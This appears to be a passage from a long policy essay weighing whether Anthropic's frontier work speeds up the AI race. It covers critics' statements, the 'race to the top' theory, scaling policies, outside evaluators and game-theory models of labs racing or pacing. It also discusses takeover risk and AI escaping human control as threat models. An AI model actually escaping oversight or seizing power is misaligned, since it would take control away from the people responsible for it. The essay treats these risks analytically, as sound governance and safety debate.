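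The usual objection is that Google and others would have scaled anyway. Google had the transformer, plenty of chips and more money than any start-up. In June 2020, the month OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers, Google researchers described GShard, a translation system with 600 billion parameters. GShard used only a small part of its network for each word, so it took much less compute to train than a GPT of that size. Still, a company doing this would very likely have built a large general-purpose language model eventually.

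Hao reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that before ChatGPT no other company in Silicon Valley or China was prepared to put comparable sums into scaling language models. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised even $1 billion for such an expensive technology without a clear idea of its use. Google's neglect of Dean's proposal supports her argument, though PaLM suggests that Google was already becoming more willing to invest in scaling before ChatGPT appeared.

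The objection therefore weakens the claim that there would have been no race without people who feared AI, but it does much less to weaken the claim that the race would have started later without them. Even a delay of two or three years would have mattered to anyone who wanted time for safety research, although nobody can say how well the world would have used it. The history is also a poor guide to what a lab should do now, because DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic already exist, and if one of them closed tomorrow, the others would still have their chips and customers.

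### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say that Anthropic is racing to be the first with recursively self-improving AI, even though it warns that such AI "could concentrate power and escape human control". They accuse the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suited it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urge readers to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

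The organisers accept that Anthropic's rivals are racing too. They say in a preamble that they single out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), contrasts this branding with the company's conduct. According to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), one of the Center's examples is that Anthropic warns the public about recursive self-improvement but pitches it to investors as a core advantage.

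*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026), on the Swiss news site Watson, reported that about 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November. Five days later, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center's newsletter, reported more than 1,000 signatories. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economics Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics and a former prime minister of Nepal. Irving, whose memo had once encouraged DeepMind to scale language models, also signed.

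The signatories want very different things. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to stop frontier development. Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, founded a movement that wants AI as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told reporters that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but all see the danger in a company that thinks its dominance serves the greater good.

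A coalition this broad is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond people who fear extinction, but not much evidence about whether Anthropic accelerates AI. Verdon can hardly object to Anthropic for speeding up AI, and someone who sells or gives away competing models may have other reasons to dislike a company that wants strict rules. The text accuses Anthropic of racing, of inconsistency and of seeking power, and an accelerationist and a pause campaigner can agree on the last two. It does not explicitly claim that dangerous AI will arrive sooner because Anthropic exists.

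Two of the signatories make that claim separately. Tegmark accuses Anthropic of "driving the race", and Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's chief executive, accuses it of "kickstarting and accelerating" the pursuit of recursive self-improvement. The Institute's evidence goes back to 2023, when Anthropic promised investors a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching" in a leaked presentation. That promise shows an early ambition, but to show that Anthropic started the pursuit, the Institute would also need evidence that OpenAI and Google had no such plans or adopted theirs because of Anthropic. Aguirre wants Anthropic to stop its work on self-improvement at once and push for binding laws that would make its competitors stop too.

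### Soares on what Anthropic's beliefs require

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also signed. Under an earlier name, the institute ran the conference that helped DeepMind find its first major investor. The day after the statement, Soares published *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (Soares, 2026), in which he judges the company by its leaders' own opinions. They acknowledge a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, and they defend building them by arguing that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than others would.

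Soares says he has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you could do it more safely than your competitors. But he is sure that anyone who takes on the job also takes on a greater duty to do everything possible to "change the circumstances" that seem to make it necessary. In his view, Anthropic uses the race as an excuse and does too little to end it.

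Soares cites a September 2026 television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned, and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that account almost immediately. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, has been much more direct. The Future of Life Institute quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. If Anthropic's leaders share that estimate, it is reasonable to expect them to give it when a journalist asks.

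Amodei has done some of what Soares asks for. In his September essay, he called for the whole industry to slow down and wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". But Anthropic told investors in its filing that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. These statements are compatible, since a company can warn of a danger while approaching it, but it is fair to ask what "if at all" means in practice and what would make Anthropic stop.

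### Zarkesh on distrust of rivals

Zarkesh left Anthropic partly because of lost confidence that the world was better off with the company in it, and published a letter to former colleagues about three months later, on 26 November. According to the letter, people at Anthropic were at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race by advancing the frontier, helping Chinese developers through distillation, and pressing OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improvement.

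Zarkesh's more original point is that Anthropic's staff have a reason to go on thinking badly of their competitors. Anthropic justifies its place at the frontier largely by saying that it doesn't trust other companies, or China, to lead, so the more trustworthy OpenAI looks, the harder it is to justify Anthropic's own acceleration. Zarkesh thinks this affects employees personally as well as the company, because those who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be doing harm. Zarkesh found that discomfort harder to avoid as other labs came to share many of Anthropic's worries.

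If Zarkesh is right, the distrust also makes a slowdown harder. Even with outside evaluators, labs that agree on limits have to trust each other to keep to the spirit of the agreement. Zarkesh welcomed OpenAI's decision to publish its pretraining losses as an "olive branch", while acknowledging that OpenAI may favour limits based on loss because they would suit it. Any limit will be open to reasonable criticism, and Zarkesh worries that even Anthropic will struggle to tell its sound objections from its commercial interests.

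This is a plausible account of how careful people end up racing, and it fits the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic well. But a belief can be true even if people have a motive for holding it. Some of Anthropic's competitors may deserve its distrust, and a lab that wrongly trusted them could give up its influence for nothing. Zarkesh also knows Anthropic's culture better than its effect on other companies. The letter contains no internal figures showing how much Google or OpenAI changed their plans because of Anthropic, although Zarkesh has since spoken to people at other labs.

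The letter is more credible because it acknowledges Anthropic's safety efforts. Zarkesh praises the company for its alignment research and for setting precedents on safety and transparency, and credits it with "meaningful unilateral sacrifices", including delaying its next frontier pretraining run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. CA23, another critic, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

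### Anthropic's answers

At the Nasdaq on 19 November, the day after the statement appeared, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start, NPR reports. He also said that the company would not let business or political pressure set the pace of its development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026). This claim about pace bears on the signatories' charge that Anthropic is racing. The delayed pretraining run supports the claim, but Zarkesh's report that safety policies gave way to competitive pressure and the company's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally count against it.

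Anthropic had answered a similar accusation in September, after a departing researcher said that it was "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company also pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology. Such safeguards may well make Claude less dangerous than its competitors, but they do not affect how fast those competitors move, and even the lab with the best safeguards could be the reason the others are hurrying.

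Amodei addressed the critics' main point more directly in an October exchange on X with Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Calvin was unhappy that Anthropic had secretly circulated a draft bill to US lawmakers, and asked why anyone should trust the company. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Amodei replied that Anthropic's strategy had always been a "race to the top". He accepts the critics' premise that a leading lab changes how its rivals behave, but expects the change to be for the better.

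## The case for a careful lab at the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) traces the idea of a race to the top to a view of AI risk that he held before Anthropic existed. He thinks the danger depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, so a lab that chooses well makes its own models safer, and other labs' models too if they copy it. He wants the overall risk from AI to be lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. That is a fair test because it includes any speeding up that Anthropic causes as well as any caution it spreads to other labs.

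Anthropic says it works at the frontier, rather than in a university or a think tank, mainly because useful safety research requires very capable models and because other companies and governments give more attention to a successful lab. Some people who have studied its strategy add that a lab in front can use its lead to do safety work before anyone catches up.

OpenAI made a similar case in its 2018 charter, arguing that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough and that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful, value-aligned project that came close to AGI first. Anthropic's theory relies on continued competition, because a company that has stopped competing has little reason to match a rival's practices.

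### Safety research on the strongest models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons for studying frontier models. The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to see how methods and faults change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, the world will need convincing evidence of this, which Anthropic expects to get only from large models.

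In the same essay, Anthropic acknowledged "a difficult trade-off", because safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It said it generally did not publish research aimed at improving capabilities, and that after training the first version of Claude in spring 2022, it prioritized safety research over releasing the model publicly. A lab can therefore study a strong model without selling it, but a lab that never sells its models will struggle to pay for new ones.

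Amodei now thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone. If he is right, Anthropic's researchers could learn much less about deception from those models than the company suggested at the time, so this argument is weaker when applied to the early years. The researchers could still use those models to develop methods, and the argument has become stronger as models have improved.

Access to a frontier model also matters more to safety researchers than whether their employer built it. According to Amodei, Anthropic has begun working with embedded outside evaluators, and a government could require every lab to admit them. Outsiders would still find it hard to run experiments that change how a lab trains its largest models, because those experiments use computing power that the lab wants for other things. A safety team inside the lab has a real advantage in that work.

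None of Anthropic's four reasons requires it to have the world's strongest model. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a lab three months behind the leader trains with about two thirds of the leader's compute (5^(−0.25) ≈ 0.67), and a lab six months behind trains with a little under half. Most problems in the leader's model should appear in the follower's soon afterwards. Being three months behind matters more if progress is accelerating, as OpenAI's recent loss figures suggest, and it matters a great deal if the leader isn't looking for the problems.

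The hope of producing convincing evidence has worked out worst. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it plans to use as its models become more capable. It admitted that its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either, and by the time researchers finish longer laboratory studies, stronger models are available. Holden Karnofsky, who led the redesign of the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence of high risk more than nine months after it had tightened its safeguards. A frontier lab can be the first to study a model and still lack evidence that would persuade a sceptical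 government, and better tests would help more with this than a stronger model would.

How much this failure matters depends on how hard alignment is. Anthropic described a range of possibilities in 2023. If alignment is easy, the company thinks its own work matters little, because disaster is unlikely anyway. If alignment is difficult but possible, its research could matter a great deal. If alignment is impossible, Anthropic would have to prove it and warn others, using the kind of evidence that has so far been ambiguous.

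*My understanding of Anthropic strategy* argues that if language models don't lead to AGI, Anthropic's research will be less useful, but its scaling will also have done less to speed up a dangerous race. This offers no reassurance about the worst case, where language models do lead to AGI and nobody can align them.

### From a job offer to a rival's policy

Amodei denies that the race to the top means hurrying to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. He wants to show that responsible practices are possible, and to use something like market pressure to spread them. His main example is hiring:

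1. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, which he calls X.
2. A candidate chooses Anthropic over other companies partly because of X.
3. Amodei asks the candidate to tell those companies that X was the reason.
4. After a few candidates have done so, the companies become "much more interested in X".

If other companies adopt the practice, Anthropic loses its advantage in hiring and has a reason to find another good practice, so the process could repeat. Amodei sees similar effects among customers and in the media. He also expects companies to adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and the public to oversee AI better when labs share detailed analyses of the risks.

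The race to the top is plausible because it can work even if rivals don't care about safety. They only have to want the same researchers, and frontier labs compete hard for a small number of them. But a company will copy a safety practice only if doing so costs less than losing the recruits. Publishing a policy costs very little, whereas holding back a new model for three months could cost far more than a few good researchers are worth. We should therefore expect the race to the top to spread cheap, visible practices well and expensive ones badly.

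Amodei's evidence is his own recruiting experience, and he does not name the practices or the companies. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the hiring effect a "cool dynamic" but worries that some candidates mention a practice to fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much researchers care about it. That mistake would do little harm if it led them to adopt a good practice.

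A successful lab can also influence the law. A government can more easily require a safeguard that a profitable company already uses, because opponents can't then call it impossible or ruinous. Karnofsky developed the idea of scaling policies with METR in 2023, before he joined Anthropic, and hoped voluntary practices would become a minimum for regulation if politicians wanted strong rules. Anthropic says the principles behind such policies helped inform early AI legislation. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act now call for frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Even CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, agrees that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

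That influence worries some people. Ivan Vendrov (2026), in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, recalls that when he worked at Anthropic, its policy staff aimed to be the US government's most trusted adviser. He sees this as a bid for power by people who sincerely consider themselves the responsible ones. Experts quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought both companies were trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. A lab may well give good advice about those rules, but a government also needs advice from people who won't be bound by them.

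### How far ahead a lab has to be

Amodei admits "a real tension" in the strategy. The leading company can pull others upward more strongly, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully.

A month earlier, Amodei had put more weight on being at the frontier. In a reply to Nathan Calvin, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he called the forces behind the race to the top "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. Calvin had also complained about a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled that better.

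The footnote changes what Anthropic has to justify. If the race to the top works from second place, its benefits are a reason to have a strong model, but not necessarily the strongest. To justify having the strongest, Anthropic would also have to show that the influence it gains by moving from second place to first outweighs the extra speed the move causes. Amodei gives the direction of both effects but doesn't estimate their size.

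Most of a lab's influence doesn't seem to depend on being first. Researchers with several job offers want good pay, plenty of computing power and colleagues they can learn from, and a lab three months behind the leader can offer all of these. Legislators want to know whether a safeguard is affordable, which any profitable lab can demonstrate. Customers care more about having the best model, so Anthropic might lose some influence over them if it fell behind. Only the leader can hold back a capability that nobody else has, as Anthropic did when it delayed its model Mythos. Amodei lists that delay among the costly choices in his reply to Calvin.

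A lab can't choose its position exactly, though, because it commits to data centres so far in advance. A lab that aims for second place could easily come fifth. That is a good reason to aim a little higher than necessary, but a weaker reason for a lab already in front to keep accelerating.

Mowshowitz objects that by building towards superintelligence so that it can lead on safety, Anthropic pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards "the top". He thinks this is a bad trade-off, especially if second place would be enough, because he considers Anthropic's version of the top "still woefully inadequate".

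Whether Amodei is right depends mostly on how hard alignment is. He believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and if so, spreading Anthropic's practices could be worth some lost time. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risks that small would require many years of slower development, even if AI helps with the safety research. In that case, Anthropic's rivals would reach superintelligence sooner and be unable to control it, even with practices as good as Anthropic's.

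### What rivals copied

Published scaling policies are the best evidence that the race to the top works. Such a policy names levels of capability, such as real help with making biological weapons, at which the lab should add safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a 2025 comparison, finds that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have a similar basic structure.

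Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight. Meta took 17, which *Don't rely on a race to the top* cites as a sign that such a race is not very fast.

Philipp Dubach's *Two Anthropics* (2026) suggests that the labs may have developed similar policies because they faced similar pressure from regulators. The dates give this some support. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such policies by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind published its policy a few days before the Seoul summit. Meta published its own about a week before the Paris summit, and the deadline explains that timing much better than the loss of job candidates does.

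OpenAI's policy is harder to explain this way, because no government had set such a deadline by December 2023. But the British government had asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its summit that November, and METR was promoting scaling policies that autumn. OpenAI could have got the idea without Anthropic's influence.

Imitation and government pressure may also have reinforced each other. The frameworks that governments asked for looked much like the one Anthropic had already published, and its example may have made the request seem reasonable. That would be a success for the race to the top, but governments would still have had to bring in the slowest companies. *Don't rely on a race to the top* recommends combining the two, with competition improving the best labs and regulation raising the minimum for the rest. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*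 (2026), Max Tegmark argues that the race might not have escalated if the labs had pushed earlier to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

Anthropic says that some companies have adopted classifiers similar to its own, which are filters that block dangerous requests and answers about biological weapons. Adopting them is a better sign of imitation than a published document, because classifiers use computing power and sometimes annoy legitimate customers. But Anthropic doesn't name the companies, and they may have acted simply because their own models had become as dangerous as Claude.

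It is even harder to tell how much Anthropic influenced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and asked other companies to accept them. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed a one-page pact that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Amodei notes that the accord supports similar steps across the industry. However, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, presents it as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures, and the companies signed it at President Trump's table. Trump's adviser David Sacks credited Trump's leadership. Trump called the pact "morally binding", so a signature does not show that a company has let any evaluators in.

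Rivals can also follow a lab that weakens its safety commitments. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It found the safeguards it introduced in 2025 manageable, but it says that those for much more capable models may be impossible without collective action. Anthropic apparently expects its rivals to copy manageable precautions but not a pause.

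Dubach proposes comparing how quickly safety practices and capabilities spread, and in May 2026 he judged that capabilities were probably spreading faster. It fits his view that the scaling policies took 3 to 17 months to reach three of Anthropic's main rivals, while Suleyman now puts Microsoft only two or three months behind the leading models. The comparison is rough, because a rival can catch up through its own research, and a safeguard that spreads slowly may still arrive in time. But safeguards have less time to spread if models keep improving faster.

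### Burning the lead

A lab that is well ahead could stop making its best model more capable, move its staff and chips to safety work, and resume capability work when a rival gets close. It would use up its lead without letting a less careful company overtake it. Unlike the arguments about research and influence, this one requires the lab to be in first place.

CA23 attributes such a plan to Anthropic and thinks it ends with a "pivotal act", a drastic use of powerful AI to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. CA23 infers this from the company's behaviour, and it conflicts with Amodei's account of the race to the top. CA23 gives the plan some credit as one of the few fully laid-out plans for making the world lastingly safe. The main practical objection is that Anthropic's lead may be less than a month.

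A one-month lead might be more useful than it sounds if AI did most of the research. If a lab's models made alignment research ten times faster, the lab could do in a month what now takes ten. That would still be far short of Lifland's "many years". If that means five years, research would have to go 60 times faster to fit into a month, with no time lost on checking the results. Rivals would have AI to help them too. If they started moving twice as fast, a lead of three months at today's rate of progress would last only six weeks.

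*Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* makes a similar objection, that the strategy makes no sense unless Anthropic expects a lead, which it is unlikely to get while everyone else is racing too. It also raises the practical problem of what to do with all the capabilities researchers while the lab waits, though Zarkesh reports that Anthropic has already moved a substantial number of them to safety work.

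A lab also has to know that it is ahead and be willing to use that lead to slow down. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that, under Anthropic's February policy, pauses no longer apply if the company believes it does not lead its competitors. Labs cannot see all of their rivals' unreleased models, so they will often be unsure whether they are ahead. They will then have a commercial incentive to assume that a rival is close behind.

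So far Anthropic has offered to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, writes that the inadequacy of this offer nearly leaves him speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, with waits adding up to 84 days. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a small first step. Anthropic's staff can carry on with older models in the meantime, so each wait delays the company's progress by less than two weeks. But if CA23 is right about the lead, even a complete stop of two weeks would use up at least half of it, and Anthropic could not offer to wait much longer unless its rivals agreed to wait as well.

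## The argument that one lab's restraint would change nothing

Anthropic's reason for not waiting longer on its own is that its rivals would carry on without it. Suleyman gave Wiblin a similar answer in 2023. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Other developers have the chips, money and researchers to build the same models.
2. They also have the motive, because strong models bring profit and power.
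3. If one lab holds back, the others will take over its chips, staff and customers, and will reach the same capabilities just as soon.
4. A lab that holds back loses influence over how its rivals build AI and how governments regulate it.
5. Holding back therefore costs influence and buys no time.

The first two premises are hard to dispute when five companies are training frontier models and buying as many chips as they can get. The fourth is probably true, though losing influence only matters if the lab was using it well. Most of the disagreement is about the third, which is the hardest to check because nobody can observe what the other labs would have done.

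The argument is that if a safer lab pauses, the future may belong to a more reckless one, such as a lab in China. It has a commercial version, about less careful companies, and a national version, about authoritarian states. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts described both in TIME before criticising them.

### Built anyway, or built just as soon

Even if somebody else would eventually build the same models, one lab's work can make them arrive sooner. Suppose a lab trains a model in January that can help a novice make a dangerous virus, and its closest rival would otherwise have trained one in July. The lab has brought that capability forward by six months. Critics who accuse the lab of acceleration are objecting to those six months, so saying that the model was coming anyway does not answer them.

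The claim that one lab's restraint would change nothing depends on three conditions. Rivals must be able to use the chips and researchers the lab gives up about as well as the lab did. They must not need the lab's results to learn what is worth building. And they must not be hurrying because of the lab. If all three conditions hold, restraint might even speed up the race, because the remaining labs would each have more chips and could start their next large training run earlier. If any of them fails, restraint gains some time, and how much is an empirical question about the particular lab.

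The last condition is awkward for Anthropic, because its race to the top depends on rivals paying close attention to what it does.

### When the rival is a state

Amodei uses the national version of the argument when he writes that not building the technology either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The argument also limits his own proposal. He thinks companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because otherwise those projects would pull ahead. He argues that the projects might then lose control of their AI, and that even if they kept control, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

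Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley hold a stronger view. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* summarises it as the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins a permanent advantage, so the only rational course is to go as fast as possible while denying chips to Beijing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how AI companies have promoted the idea in newspaper advertisements and white papers, and quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who made the argument in an essay against AI safety regulation. These promoters have money at stake, which is a reason to check the argument carefully, but they can still be right about China. Leavy (2026) used the argument against Amodei in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, siding with Donald Trump on the importance of winning four days after Amodei called for a slowdown.

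The education writer Stefan Bauschard gives the most detailed reply to Amodei's passage on China in *The Race to What?* (2026). He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he calls Amodei's case an "incomplete link chain", a debaters' term for an argument that skips the steps between its cause and its predicted disaster. As Bauschard summarizes it, the case is that China could dominate the world because it is authoritarian and might lead in AI. He asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. One country might have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He argues that a lead matters when it lets one side do something the other can't counter, such as a cyberattack that American systems could neither detect nor recover from. Drones also require minerals, factories, trained engineers and supply lines,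 which a higher benchmark score doesn't provide.

The demand for detail is fair, but a general lead in AI could matter more than a lead in most other technologies, because a strong enough model might speed up the design of drones, factories and cyberattacks at once. Bauschard responds by asking why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh everything else.

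He also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while treating Chinese AI as an obedient tool of the state. That isn't quite right, because Amodei considers both possibilities in the same sentence. That sentence is weaker where it describes the risks as ones "that US companies are carefully preventing", because Amodei says elsewhere in the essay that Anthropic has had milder incidents similar to OpenAI's Hugging Face one.

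Bauschard's last objection is that racing could start the conflict it is supposed to prevent. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise concludes that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. If so, a larger American lead could increase the risk of conflict as well as the margin of safety.

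Even if Amodei is right about China, the national version does little to justify scaling by any single American lab. According to the commercial version, OpenAI, Google and the others would quickly fill the gap if Anthropic held back, so the United States would keep its lead. Anthropic's restraint could help China only if the other American labs failed to fill the gap, and in that case it would also slow the frontier. A lab can use either version to defend its own scaling, but the two don't support each other.

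The national version of this argument is much more relevant to a slowdown by all the American labs together. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and considers this more important than its research lead of a few months. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks might let it do research about 1.9 times faster from the same starting point. It could therefore match the Chinese pace with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety, security or paying customers. The estimate depends on export controls continuing to work, and on American labs being able to stop the theft and distillation of their models. If they can't, racing won't protect the lead either, because each new American model will help China catch up.

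### A game between two labs

The commercial version of the argument is that racing is the best choice for each lab whatever the others do. A small game shows when that would be true. Two equally strong labs each choose to pace or to race without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's.

| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
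| Lab A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. Racing is better by one point either way, and the same is true for B, so the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma where both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both paced. Promises don't help, because even a lab that is certain its rival will pace does better by racing. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a fine for racing worth more than one point, which would make pacing better whatever the other lab does.

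Repetition can help too. Suppose the labs play again with every new generation of models, and each will pace until the other races, then race in every later round. A lab that races first gets 4 once and 2 from then on, instead of 3 every time. Pacing is worthwhile as long as the lab cares at least half as much about each round as about the one before it. But a lab might expect one round to decide everything, leaving no later round in which the other lab could punish it.

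Now lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5:

| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| Lab A races | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does better by pacing if B paces, and by racing if B races. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, both labs pacing or both racing, and both labs prefer the first. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the idea to states racing towards superintelligence and calls it a trust dilemma. Neither lab gains by breaking an agreement to pace if the other keeps it, so each needs only assurance that the other will.

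However, A needs fairly strong assurance that B will pace. If A thinks B will pace with probability q, pacing is worth 1 + 2q to A on average and racing is worth 2 + 0.5q, so A should pace only if q is above two thirds. If being left behind were worth 0 instead of 1, q would have to be above 80 per cent. Assurance is harder to get with five labs, because a lab that needs to be two-thirds sure that all four rivals will pace, and treats their choices as independent, has to be about 90 per cent sure of each one.

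Still, a stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that anything that solves a prisoner's dilemma will also solve a stag hunt, and that building trust between AI companies makes the problem less severe.

### Which game the labs think they are in

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies the prisoner's dilemma as a central assumption of people who favour racing, and rejects it partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race too. The fact that labs are racing also doesn't show that winning is in any lab's interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to cities that each drag a wooden horse through their own gates for fear that an enemy will get one first. Some of the horses may hold treasure and others enemy soldiers.

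What matters is how good it would be to win alone, and this depends on the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, works this out. Call that chance p, the value of winning with AI under control W, and the harm if control fails D. If nobody builds, the payoff is zero. Building alone is then better than joint restraint only if

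(1 − p) × W > p × D, or equivalently p < W ÷ (W + D)

If the disaster is as bad as winning is good, a lab does better by building alone whenever the risk of disaster is below 50 per cent. The limit falls to 10 per cent if the disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the limit, the game is a stag hunt. The formula omits the harm of losing the race because that harm doesn't matter to a lab whose rival is holding back. It does affect how sure the lab must be that its rival will hold back, as the change from two thirds to 80 per cent showed.

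According to the same post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more. Sam Altman calls the risk "not zero", and Demis Hassabis calls it "probably non-negligible". If Amodei and Musk think losing control would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good, then by their own estimates they are in a stag hunt. That seems a modest assumption about a disaster that could kill everyone. Altman's and Hassabis's statements are too vague to show whether the same is true of them.

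This conclusion might not hold for a lab leader who values winning very highly. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and someone who expects that might think a large risk worth taking. But patients would get the cures whichever lab found them, and labs that pace keep building, so most of the benefit would still arrive, only later. W should therefore include only what a lab gains by winning alone. The post assigns zero to not building at all, and joint pacing is worth more than that, so the game becomes a stag hunt at an even lower level of risk.

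Altman, Musk and Amodei have all publicly supported a joint slowdown, but this doesn't show which game they think they are in, because both labs prefer joint pacing to a joint race in either one. A better test is whether a lab would pace if it were sure that everyone else would. Amodei seems willing to. He writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If so, a lab would gain little by cheating. His embedded evaluators would provide the assurance that cooperation in a stag hunt requires. But he also wants governments to require other companies to admit them, which suggests that he doesn't expect all his rivals to share his view.

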